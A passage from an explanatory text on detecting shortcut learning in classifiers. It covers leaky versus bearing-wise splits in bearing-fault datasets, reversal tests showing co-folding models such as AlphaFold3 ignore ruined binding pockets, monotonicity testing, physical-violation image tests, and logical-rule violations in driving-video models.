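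The stricter split may lower a classifier's score even if the classifier uses no shortcut, because holding out bearings for the test leaves fewer for training. Rosa and colleagues found evidence that the number of training bearings matters. They measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random recording with a given fault gets a higher score for that fault than a random recording without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect classifier 100%. The average AUROC of their network fell from 91.1% to 79.8% when they trained it on one third of the damaged bearings instead of two thirds. When they kept all the training bearings but used only half of each recording, it fell only to 90.4%. Both changes halved the amount of training data, so most of the 11.3-point drop came from the loss of variety among the bearings.

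Vieira and colleagues avoid this problem by training a network once and changing only the test set. One test set contains only recordings of bearings absent from the training set, and the others include recordings of bearings the network was trained on. Differences between the network's scores therefore can't come from the number of training bearings.

They did this with three datasets and the same type of neural network. The University of Ottawa's UORED-VAFCLS dataset has 20 bearings, five for each of four fault types. Researchers there recorded each bearing when healthy, then with a slight fault and then with a severe one. Vieira and colleagues took 17 bearings from Paderborn University's dataset, six healthy and eleven with damage that had developed in endurance tests. Each has 20 recordings at each of four combinations of speed, torque and force. They used only damaged drive-end bearings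 from Case Western's dataset and trained each network on three recordings, one for each fault type.

The table gives the Macro AUROC, the average AUROC across fault types, in per cent. The network received the raw signal, its frequency spectrum, or its envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat.

| Dataset | What the test set contains | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
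|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Unfamiliar bearings only | 87.3 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| Ottawa | Some training bearings, now with severe faults | 90.2 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ottawa | Later parts of the training recordings | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Paderborn | Unfamiliar bearings only | 54.3 | 61.3 | 77.0 |
| Paderborn | Training bearings in a new operating condition | 86.9 | 92.3 | 87.8 |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, repeat recordings | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
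| Paderborn | Later parts of the training recordings | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Case Western | Unfamiliar bearings only | 63.2 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Case Western | Training bearings at new loads | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Case Western | Later parts of the training recordings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The Case Western network scored almost perfectly at loads absent from its training data when the bearings themselves were in that data, but did only moderately better than guessing on new bearings. With one training bearing per fault type, nothing in the data separates the traits of a fault from those of the bearing that has it. A network trained on the smallest pits at one load reached an AUROC of 94.8% for inner-race faults in new bearings, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-race faults. It evidently learned something about inner-race faults that applies to other bearings, but almost nothing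 of the kind about outer-race faults.

In the Case Western comparison, the unfamiliar bearings also have pits of unfamiliar sizes, so some of the drop could come from the change of size. The dataset can't separate the effect of changing the bearing from the effect of changing the pit size, because no two drive-end bearings in this selection share both a fault type and a pit size. Rosa and colleagues found no apparent relation between pit size and their network's score, so size is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

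The Paderborn results help separate the effect of operating condition from that of bearing identity. When the bearings were familiar, a new operating condition lowered the score by 8 to 12 points compared with repeat recordings. Unfamiliar bearings lowered it by a further 11 to 33 points. Load and speed therefore affect the score on their own, and splitting by condition is a reasonable way to test for their effect. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnostics* (Najah, 2026), a master's thesis that uses the same dataset, gives a physical reason: for one naturally damaged bearing, the operating condition changed the signal almost as much as the damage did.

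Leakage could also mislead engineers choosing the network's input. On the Paderborn data, the frequency spectrum looked best in the split by operating condition, but the envelope spectrum was clearly best for unfamiliar bearings.

For the Ottawa data, testing on severe faults in bearings also used for training added only 3 to 6 points. Only the severe-fault recordings in that test set came from training bearings, which limits the possible effect. The training data also included healthy recordings of each of those bearings, so identifying a bearing was not enough to determine whether it was damaged.

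Vieira and colleagues report that every increase from leakage is statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.01 at most. These p-values probably overstate the certainty for Ottawa and Paderborn, because each comes from 20 random splits of the same 20 or 17 bearings. The Paderborn scores for unfamiliar bearings also vary widely between splits, with a standard deviation of about 18 points for both the raw signal and the frequency spectrum. Still, most of the Paderborn and Case Western increases are too large for this to change the conclusion.

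Najah reports a similar drop using conventional classifiers. When recordings from the same Paderborn bearing could appear in both the training and test sets, the macro F1 score (the F1 score averaged over the classes) reached 0.998. It fell to 0.57 when Najah repeatedly trained the same type of classifier on all the bearings but one and tested it on the one left out. The training set did change here, but it lost only one of 32 bearings each time. Few bearings have combined inner- and outer-race damage, though, so leaving one of them out removed a large share of that class's variety. The failures clustered on particular bearings, which an average score would hide. The classifier got almost none of the recordings right for several damaged bearings and one healthy one.

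Some published results suggest the opposite. The original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict bearing-wise split, and two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, although they describe the papers' instructions as clear.

### Scores without leakage

Vieira and colleagues also measured how well properly tuned classifiers perform using only bearing-wise splits. For this they added a fourth dataset, HUST bearing, from Hanoi. It has 33 bearings, of which 5 are healthy, 14 have one fault and 14 have two. They did not test leaky splits on this dataset, so its results don't show how much leakage inflates scores.

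The table compares their best neural network with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest received a few hand-chosen measurements, including the vibration strength at each characteristic frequency. The figures are Macro AUROCs in per cent, averaged over 100 splits.

| Dataset | Bearings | Best neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | 93.1 | 85.6 |
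| Paderborn | 17 | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Case Western | 20 | 74.5 | 85.1 |
| Hanoi | 33 | 76.9 | 80.5 |

The random forest did better on two of the four datasets. Vieira and colleagues suggest that leaked tests may have exaggerated the advantage of deep learning in earlier work, because large networks are good at memorising. The table is consistent with this but does not prove it, since the two methods also received different inputs. The table also shows that physics-based features don't always produce the better classifier.

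Adding training bearings improved the average score on every dataset. For Ottawa, Vieira and colleagues varied the number of training bearings per fault type from one to four while keeping the total number of samples processed in training about the same. The score still rose, so the benefit came from the variety of bearings. However, training on four of the five bearings per fault type leaves only one for testing.

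### How common leaky splits are

Vieira and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found the problem in most studies. In a review covering 2008 to 2020, 40 of the 41 studies that used the Case Western data had designs open to this bias. Only 6 of 55 papers on bearing diagnosis published between 2020 and 2024 split their data rigorously.

Vieira and colleagues then examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by a condition such as load, speed or noise level, and one did not describe its split. None reported a bearing-wise split. All but one reported results above 97%, and five reported 100%. They drew ten of the papers at random from one journal and the other eight from elsewhere, so the sample doesn't give a precise rate for the whole field.

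Awareness of the problem has since grown, but practice remains mixed. *Lightweight Time-Frequency Vibration Sensing for Consumer Device Condition Monitoring* (2026) splits the Paderborn data by bearing but the Case Western data by load, on the grounds that bearing identifiers are not consistently available. Rosa and colleagues had inferred the bearings' identities from the motor end, fault type and pit size.

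A split by load is still useful for studying load, if researchers report it as such. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, include separate tests for changes in load, pit size and bearing identity, among others. They warn that splits by condition can leak bearing identity, but keep a Case Western test in which only the load and the resulting speed change. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) likewise states that its Case Western tests concern changes in operating condition, not independent bearings.

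### The dispute over splitting by fault size

Hendriks and colleagues split the Case Western data by pit size, for example training on the smallest pits and testing on the two larger sizes. Each damaged bearing has a single pit, so this split also puts each damaged bearing in either training or testing, never both. There is only one pair of healthy bearings, and they assigned its recordings to the three size groups by load, so the same healthy bearings appeared in both training and testing. A classifier could still label the healthy recordings correctly by recognising that pair.

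Rosa and colleagues removed these recordings from training by having their network predict separately whether each fault type is present, rather than assign one label from a list that includes "healthy". A bearing with a ball fault can then serve as an example without an inner-race fault, so training does not need the recordings of the healthy pair. But healthy bearings also sit opposite the damaged ones in the other recordings. Vieira and colleagues treat these as the same two bearings throughout, so they trained on healthy vibration from one end of the motor and tested on healthy vibration from the other.

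Matania and colleagues favour splitting by the shape of the fault for a different reason. A real fault will almost never have exactly the same shape as one in the training data, so a classifier that has learned particular shapes will fail in use. They tested two simple classifiers that received only four statistics of each signal, such as its mean and variance. Accuracy was close to 90% when they divided windows of the Case Western recordings at random, but when they held out each fault shape in turn, it fell below the accuracy of always giving the most common label in the training set.

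Vieira and colleagues accept splitting by fault size for Case Western and Paderborn, where each bearing has only one fault size. They object to it as a general rule because a fault can grow. In the Ottawa data, such a split could put a bearing with a slight fault in the training set and the same bearing with a severe fault in the test set. They did this in their fixed-model experiment, and the score rose by 3 to 6 points.

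A bearing-wise split can also fail if two bearings have nearly identical artificial pits, because one may end up on each side and a classifier might recognise the shape of the pit. Rosa and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the Case Western data, each with two thirds of the damaged bearings in training. Their network's average AUROC was 91.1% when they mixed pit sizes at random and 84.4% when they held out one whole size. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of training data in the mixed split. Another possible explanation, based on Matania and colleagues' argument, is that the mixed split makes the test easier by including pit sizes already present in training. Both the training and test sets changed in this comparison, so it can't show which explanation is right. Testing a fixed model on unfamiliar bearings, some with familiar pit sizes and some with unfamiliar ones,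 would give better evidence.

Engineers should choose the split based on how the classifier will be used. If it will monitor new bearings, they must hold out whole bearings. If it must also recognise faults of unfamiliar sizes, they need to hold out both whole bearings and fault sizes, which requires several bearings for each size.

### The same bearing before and after damage

A bearing-wise split puts all recordings of a bearing on the same side. In one case, dividing them does not create a leak. Suppose engineers train on a recording of a healthy Ottawa bearing and test on a recording of the same bearing after it developed an inner-race fault. A classifier that recognises the bearing and repeats its earlier label will wrongly predict "healthy", which lowers its score.

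Vieira and colleagues therefore describe this as a harder test, not as leakage. It resembles the recordings in the load example that went against the pattern. It can also help explain why a classifier fails. A classifier that does badly on unfamiliar bearings may have memorised the training bearings, or the new bearings may be very different. If it fails when a familiar bearing changes from healthy to faulty, the second explanation is much less likely.

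This works only if the training labels for that bearing would lead a classifier to the wrong answer. If the training set also contains the same bearing with a slight inner-race fault, recognising the bearing narrows the possible answers to "healthy" and "inner-race fault", which helps the classifier label a later recording of a severe inner-race fault.

### Moving the sensor

A change of sensor position needs a more careful rule than a change of bearing. Vibration reaches each sensor through a different part of the machine, which can weaken the signal, strengthen some frequencies and add vibration from other parts. As with a change of load, a small fault may be detectable in one recording but not in the other. But the balls strike a pit at the same rate wherever the sensor is. If the strikes are clearly visible at both positions, a classifier that diagnoses the machine as a whole should find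 the same fault from either sensor.

The rule changes again if the classifier is meant to diagnose only the bearing nearest the sensor. In most Case Western recordings, the bearing at one end of the motor is damaged and the bearing at the other end is healthy. Vieira and colleagues label each sensor's recording with the condition of the bearing nearest that sensor, so two simultaneous recordings have different correct labels. A test that required the classifier to give both recordings the same label would count correct predictions as failures.

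There is less direct evidence about sensor position than about bearings or loads. Rosa and colleagues found that one network trained on signals from both ends did better than two separate networks, with an average AUROC of 91.1% against 88.4%. It also rarely misidentified which end had the fault. Signals from the two positions therefore have enough in common for one network to learn from both. However, both positions were in the training data, so the result does not show how well the network would do at a new position.

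*A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023) comes closer to testing a new position by training classifiers on drive-end faults and testing them on fan-end faults with pits of 21 thousandths of an inch. Rosa and colleagues report that the accuracy of one simple method fell from 85.8% under a random split to 69.5%. The damaged bearings changed along with the position, so the drop can't be attributed to the sensor. Vieira and colleagues' treatment of healthy bearings has the same limitation, because their healthy training and test signals come from different bearings as well as different sensors. The change of measurement set-up in Knap and colleagues' benchmark is a change in the number of readings per second, and all its Case Western signals come from the drive end.

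To isolate the effect of sensor position, researchers would need to train a classifier on data from one sensor, then test it on simultaneous recordings from two sensors of bearings left out of training. The bearings, faults and loads would then be the same in both tests. They would also have to limit the comparison to faults that both sensors can detect.

Factories often organise their data by sensor because nobody recorded which bearing was in the machine at the time. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors in that case, since each sensor usually sits close to one bearing. A sensor may also pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so they recommend holding out groups of nearby sensors where possible. If the classifier will run on new machines, the factory should hold out entire machines.

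### Shortcuts that a bearing-wise split leaves in place

A split can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works in the training set and fails in the test set. Vieira and colleagues give the example of electrical interference that is present in every faulty recording and absent from every healthy one. A classifier that detects the interference will be right even about bearings it wasn't trained on, so even a strict split by bearing won't expose the shortcut. This could matter in practice, because Matania and colleagues report interference of unclear origin in the Paderborn data.

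Other variables can also coincide with the fault across all the bearings in a dataset. *When Labels Are Scarce* warns that in the Ottawa data, fault type is correlated with the bearing's manufacturer and the load, and that recording conditions vary with the stage of damage. Vieira and colleagues say all the Ottawa recordings were made at one load and speed, so the two papers disagree about the load. In the Hanoi data, bearings also differ in geometry, so a drop in performance on an unfamiliar bearing could come from its dimensions rather than its individual traits.

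Another problem is that every fault in the Case Western and Hanoi datasets is artificial. In tests published with the Paderborn dataset, classifiers trained on artificial damage did poorly on damage that had developed naturally. Splitting an artificial dataset by bearing can't reveal this weakness, because if a classifier relies on the clean edges of a machined pit, the test bearings have those edges too.

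Researchers can remove some of these correlations by collecting more data, such as by recording healthy bearings with the same equipment and in the same sessions as the faulty ones. If interference then appears equally often in both classes, it no longer predicts the label. Researchers can do this only for variables they have thought of, and a dataset that someone else recorded years ago may not list those variables.

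## Changing the input in ways whose effect physics predicts

Splitting a dataset can't expose a shortcut that works in every recording, such as electrical interference that accompanies every fault. Engineers can break such a correlation by altering an input in a way whose effect on the correct answer follows from physics. They then compare the classifier's outputs before and after the change.

Some alterations, such as a brief change of load, should not change the label, while others should reverse it. For example, if the engineers filter out all the vibration that the damage produces, nothing left in the recording justifies the label "faulty". The table shows how four classifiers would label altered versions of a recording of a damaged bearing at high load, which all four originally label "faulty".

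| What the classifier relies on | Lower the load (the label should stay) | Remove the strikes (the label should change) |
|---|---|---|
| The balls striking the pit | Stays: pass | Changes: pass |
| Load | Changes: fail | Stays: fail |
| Electrical interference | Stays: pass | Stays: fail |
| Nothing (always "faulty") | Stays: pass | Stays: fail |

Lowering the load is an invariance test, and it catches a classifier only if the engineers have guessed the right confound. Removing the strikes is a reversal test, which applies the necessary-evidence rule. Engineers need to know the cause but not the confound to use this test, so it catches even a classifier that relies on interference nobody has noticed. However, they need both types of test, because a classifier that outputs "faulty" only when it detects both strikes and interference would pass the reversal test.

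### Altering a protein's binding site

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models are neural networks that predict a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule (the ligand) attached to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran reversal tests on four of these models: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

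These models predict the coordinates of atoms rather than class labels, so they cannot output "does not bind". But they can place the ligand anywhere on the protein, so a model can respond to a ruined pocket by moving the ligand elsewhere. Researchers can test classifiers in the same way, by removing the physical cause of an answer and checking whether the answer changes, but the failure rates found for these models do not apply to classifiers.

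The models do well on ordinary benchmarks. AlphaFold3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured position when it isn't given the pocket's location, compared with 38% for the previous best method.

The first test used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP's phosphate groups are negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold them in place. Masters and colleagues changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains lie within 3.5 Å of the ATP.

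| Alteration | New amino acids | Expected physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | All glycine, which has almost no side chain | ATP loses most of the attraction that held it. |
| Packing | All phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | The side chains fill the pocket and push ATP out. |
| Inversion | Each very different from the original | The pocket no longer suits ATP in shape or chemistry. |

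For the inversion, they measured how different two amino acids are with the Miyata distance,

d = √((Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²),

where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences. Large, positively charged lysine became glycine, for example, and small, negatively charged aspartate became bulky tryptophan.

With the original pocket, AlphaFold3 placed the ATP 0.2 Å from its measured position, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the least accurate model, placed it 2.2 Å away. After the removal, all four models predicted the same binding mode as before. After the packing, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still placed the ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two still favoured that region. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. After the inversion, the ATP also stayed in its original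 pocket. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 predicted a favourable contact between the ATP and one of the new tryptophans, so the changes had some effect on their output.

The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that none of the four models had been trained on, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor bound to it. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the inhibitor correctly even in the original pocket. The other three placed it correctly there and barely moved it after any of the alterations, so they can't simply have been reproducing a memorised structure of that complex.

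Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes from the standard CASF-2016 dataset. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% placed the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position when the pocket was intact. After the alterations, this fell to 42–52%, depending on the alteration. AlphaFold3 therefore responds to a ruined pocket in some cases, but the figure should be close to zero if the ligand can no longer bind.

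A reviewer objected that AlphaFold3's confidence fell below 90 after the alterations, which might warn users not to trust the result. In the *Peer Review File* published with the study, Masters and colleagues replied that fewer than 5% of the CASF predictions had an average ligand confidence above 90, although about 80% were correct. A threshold of 90 would therefore discard nearly all the correct predictions too.

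The models' other inputs may explain part of the failure. Most co-folding models also receive an alignment of related protein sequences. A database search will probably find the same relatives after a few amino acids are changed, so this part of the input stays the same. That can't be the full explanation, because Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 had the same problem without alignments. Engineers who test a classifier need to check whether its other inputs still contain the information they removed. If a bearing classifier also receives temperature readings, filtering the vibration leaves a trace of the fault in the temperature data, and "faulty" may still be the right answer.

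### Altering the ligand and checking the physics

Masters and colleagues also altered ligands while leaving the protein unchanged. The enzyme glucose dehydrogenase binds glucose through hydrogen bonds with the sugar's alcohol groups. They capped these groups one at a time with methyl groups, which weakens the bonding and adds bulk. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the ligand out of the pocket. Boltz-1 left even the fully capped version near its original position, while Chai-1 moved the ligand out after the first methyl group.

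In another test, they replaced ATP's phosphates with positively charged groups, which changed its charge from −3 to as much as +3. The positively charged pocket should repel a positively charged ligand. A single positive group had little effect on any model's prediction. At +3, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the ligand out of the pocket, while the other two models hardly moved it.

Masters and colleagues acknowledged to a reviewer that no experiment has confirmed that these altered combinations fail to bind. They relied instead on funnel metadynamics, a simulation of atomic motion that makes the ligand enter and leave the pocket often enough to estimate how much of the time it is bound. The table gives the probability that the ligand is bound, averaged over three runs.

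| Protein and ligand | Probability of being bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, original pocket | 0.61 |
| CDK2 and ATP, after removal | 0.42 |
| CDK2 and ATP, after packing or inversion | 0.00 |
| Glucose, unmodified | 0.91 |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 0.06 |
| Glucose with three or more methyl groups | 0.00 |
| ATP with one to three positive groups | 0.00 |

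In these results, ATP still binds fairly often after the removal, so a model that leaves it in the pocket is not clearly wrong. The packing and inversion tests are much better evidence of mistakes. Glucose with one methyl group also stays bound most of the time. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's immediate response to that methyl group as expected, but according to their simulation, the three models that barely moved the ligand were more accurate. A test that counts every movement as a success would reward a model that moves the ligand after any change.

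The simulations' accuracy also depends on their assumptions. During the review, Masters and colleagues tried two less computationally demanding calculations, which disagreed with the simulations. One estimated that ATP binds more strongly to the packed pocket (−236 kJ/mol) than to the original (−194 kJ/mol). They considered both methods too crude to trust, which is plausible, since the method behind these estimates gave erratic results for the other ligands. But the disagreement means that the expected answer in this study depends on the choice of method, unlike a bearing's characteristic frequency.

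### The objection that altered inputs are unnatural

No natural protein is likely to line an ATP pocket with 11 phenylalanines, so the altered pockets are outside the training distribution of a network trained on natural proteins. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the models go wrong on ordinary complexes. Another of the study's reviewers found the failures unsurprising because developers built these models for pairs known to bind.

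Whether this makes the failures acceptable depends on what users claim the models can do. If they claim only that AlphaFold3 fills gaps between known structures, it need not handle a pocket full of phenylalanine. If they claim it has learned the forces between atoms, it should still work, because the same forces act in an unnatural pocket. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, conclude from such tests that co-folding models tend to interpolate within their training data. The type of failure supports this, because the models mostly left the ligand where it was, whereas a strange input alone might have led them to place it almost anywhere.

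Tests on unaltered complexes avoid the objection. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model, Protenix, on 2,600 real complexes that became public after the models' training data ended. The models were correct less often on complexes that were less similar to the training data. They struggled mainly with unfamiliar ligand positions, often in familiar pockets, rather than with finding the pocket. A version of Boltz-1 with added physical constraints produced far fewer overlapping atoms, but its accuracy depended just as much on similarity to the training data. A structure can therefore look physically plausible even if the model has not inferred where the ligand binds.

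*Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* found the same bias towards a familiar pocket when testing a real drug, zovegalisib. The drug binds to a mutant form of the protein PI3Kα at a site away from the ATP pocket. Every model tested put it in the ATP pocket, about 16 Å from its true position.

Results for real mutations are mixed. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy in predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, especially when the mutation had a strong effect. But *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* reports that Boltz-2's predictions of how strongly drugs inhibit proteins, including drug-resistant mutants, had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.82 with measurements. Using each drug's average potency gave only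 0.53, which suggests that Boltz-2 captures more than that average. The result doesn't contradict those for altered pockets, because they concern ligand position rather than drug potency.

Sorting molecules into binders and non-binders is closer to a classifier's task. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 sorted them very well for some proteins and badly for others, and did better when the binders resembled molecules in a database used to train it.

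Researchers still disagree about what the models have learned. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled rare structures from Boltz-2 and found physically realistic changes of shape, but also a bias towards states close to the training data. *Boltz-Perturb* argues that Boltz-2 already encodes correct binding positions and that its sampling procedure often misses them. If so, a reversal test would correctly show that the output is unreliable but would underestimate what the network has learned. Either way, the objection about unnatural inputs is not enough to defend the claim that the models reliably predict binding from physics, because they also depend on familiar examples when the input is unaltered.

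### Searching for broken monotonicity rules

In these studies, researchers chose each alteration by hand. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) automated that choice for classifiers that should obey a direction rule. Their work is in software testing and was aimed at quality control, not at detecting shortcuts.

One example is a model that decides the size of a loan, under the rule that a longer current contract should never lead to a smaller loan. All five training examples obey this rule, and a simple decision tree fits them all. Yet the tree breaks the rule for an applicant with an income of $30,000, giving a "high" loan if the contract length is 9 but only a "medium" loan if it is 10.

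Sharma and Wehrheim's method needs only the classifier's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Feed the classifier mostly random inputs and record its answers.
2. Train a decision tree to imitate those answers.
3. Translate the tree into logical formulas and have a solver find two inputs that break the rule.
4. Try both inputs on the original classifier. If it breaks the rule too, the search is over.
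5. If not, add its answers to the tree's training data and search again.

They trained nine learning algorithms on each of ten datasets and tested the resulting 90 classifiers. Their method found violations in 68 classifiers, while two kinds of random testing found them in 58 and 42. The random methods also found violations in 9 classifiers where their method found none, bringing the total to 77. One of the learning algorithms, LightGBM, had a setting that was supposed to guarantee monotonicity, but their method still found violations in two of its ten classifiers. The random methods found none in those ten. Engineers who build a rule into a classifier therefore still need to check that it holds.

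A single counterexample is weak evidence of a shortcut. The search looks for any pair that breaks the rule, however rare, and doesn't estimate how often the classifier breaks it. Many of the pairs also start from random inputs, so they may describe people or objects that don't exist. Some of the rules are doubtful too, because Sharma and Wehrheim chose them partly from their own assumptions. One rule required that a classifier predicting a high income for someone still predict it if that person were older, although many people earn less after they retire.

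The later screening procedure of Li and colleagues is meant to catch such doubtful rules before testing begins.

### Images that break physical rules

For *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) used rendering software, which calculates how light travels through a scene, to produce 500 groups of images. Each group has one physically consistent image and ten with a violation, such as an object with no shadow, an object floating above the floor or a mirror that reflects the wrong object. Esfahani and colleagues used 300 of the groups to train three vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text, to classify each image as "clean" or as one of the ten types of violation.

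The classifier learns the physical rules from the training labels, so Esfahani and colleagues held out the method of producing each violation instead. For example, they can make a shadow point the wrong way by changing the lighting or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering. The training images use only one of these methods, and the hardest test uses the other. A separate test keeps the methods but changes the objects, materials and lighting.

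The table gives macro F1 scores in per cent for one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and for people.

| Who was tested, and on what | Clean or violated | Exact label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, new scenes of the same kind | 94.8 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA, new objects, materials and lighting | 86.7 | 52.4 |
| LLaVA, new methods of producing violations | 77.9 | 40.8 |
| People, new scenes of the same kind | 96.0 | 82.0 |

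If the model had learned only the physical rules, the method of producing a violation should have made little difference. Its exact-label score fell 23.2 points, which suggests that it relied partly on traces of the method. The human scores come from three raters who judged 220 standard images. There are no human scores for the hardest test, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from violations that are harder to see. Esfahani and colleagues tried to limit differences in visibility by matching the size of the affected area and the strength of the effect across methods.

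Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because there are ten violated images for every clean one, so a classifier that labels every image "violated" is 90.9% accurate. Before training, LLaVA came close to doing this and recognised only 2% of the clean images.

### Editing traces and sham edits

An edit can leave traces unrelated to the physics. Esfahani and colleagues warn that pasting in a shadow can leave a visible edge, and removing the dark area where an object touches the floor can leave a bright halo. In an early trial, LLaVA recognised 98% of the images with this contact shadow missing. It may have relied on the missing shadow or on the halo, and the trial could not distinguish these explanations.

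A sham edit can separate these explanations. The researcher edits a clean image by the same process without changing the physics it shows, for instance by cutting out a shadow and pasting an identical one back. The correct label is still "clean". If the classifier outputs "missing shadow" or any other violation more often for sham-edited images than for unedited clean ones, it is responding to the editing. Esfahani and colleagues inspected the differences between clean and altered images, but do not describe any sham-edited clean images. They would need such images in both the training and test sets, because otherwise any trace of editing in the training set predicts a violation.

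For a bearing classifier, the real edit removes the strikes and their related frequencies. The sham edit removes bands of the same width and energy at frequencies unrelated to the fault. Suppose engineers apply each edit to 100 recordings that the classifier labels "faulty". The table gives three invented results.

| "Faulty" disappears after the real edit | "Faulty" disappears after the sham edit | Likely explanation |
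|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 5 of 100 | The label depends on the strikes. |
| 85 of 100 | 80 of 100 | Filtering of any kind disturbs the classifier. |
| 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | The classifier relies on something else. |

Without the sham edit, the engineers could not tell the first result from the second, and both classifiers would seem to pass. The control matters most when the output changes. In the co-folding tests, the ligand mostly stayed in place, so comparing the predictions with those for the unaltered pocket was enough to show the failure. When a model did move the ligand, researchers would need to change the same number of amino acids far from the pocket to find out whether the model was responding to the pocket or to any large change in the sequence.

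Physical alterations need the same control. Engineers might replace a damaged bearing with a healthy one and check that the classifier no longer labels the machine "faulty", but taking a machine apart can change its vibration. They should therefore also remove and refit the damaged bearing, record the vibration again, and check that the label is still "faulty".

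## Checking outputs against logical rules

Most of the tests described so far compare a classifier's outputs for two related inputs. If a classifier can give one input several labels, engineers can also check whether those labels are compatible. This check doesn't require altering the input or knowing the correct labels.

### Writing a rule in propositional logic

Propositional logic combines simple true-or-false statements using symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Let Red mean that the classifier labels a traffic light red, and Green that it labels the light green. The rule that a light can't be both is ¬(Red ∧ Green), which is equivalent to

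¬Red ∨ ¬Green.

In words, at least one of the two labels must be absent. Logicians call a list of items joined by "or", like this one, a clause. A prediction breaks a clause only if every item is false. If a classifier outputs "traffic light", "red" and "green" for the same light, both items are false, so the prediction breaks the rule. At least one of the colours must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

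In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) applied such rules to 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators had already drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of 41 labels for what is in the box, what it is doing and where it is. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules for these labels by hand. They were doing computer vision and neurosymbolic AI research to build models that obey safety requirements, not to detect shortcuts.

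| Kind of rule | Number | Example | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 214 | A traffic light is not both red and green. | ¬Red ∨ ¬Green |
| Implication | 27 | Anything that is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. | ¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist |
| At least one | 2 | Every box contains some kind of road user or traffic light. | Pedestrian ∨ Car ∨ Cyclist ∨ … |

The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which about 5 million satisfy all 243 rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings". People sometimes break that rule, so a correct prediction could break it too.

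### Counting violations

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video models without using the rules, so the rules were held out. For each box, a model gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the prediction includes the labels whose scores exceed a chosen threshold. They counted violations in three ways:

- the share of predictions that break at least one rule
- the average number of rules that a prediction breaks
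- the share of the 243 rules that a model breaks at least once.

They repeated the counts for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. For every model, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule, and the share rose to 99% at a threshold of 0.9. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports a slightly lower minimum for the same results, 89% at any threshold. All six models labelled some traffic lights as both red and green. One correctly labelled a light as red, then labelled it as both red and green in the next frame.

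The RCGRU model had a higher detection score than the C2D model (30.8 against 27.6 out of 100), but its outputs broke more rules.

Lights labelled both red and green may be much rarer than the 90% figure suggests, because none of the three counts separates contradictory labels from missing ones. Raising the threshold can only remove labels from a prediction, so it makes violations of the exclusion rules rarer and violations of the "at least one" rules more common. A model that outputs every label breaks all 214 exclusion rules, while one that outputs no labels breaks only the two "at least one" rules. In the experiment, most predictions broke roughly two rules, and violations were most common at the highest threshold. Many predictions may therefore have lacked a road user or a location.

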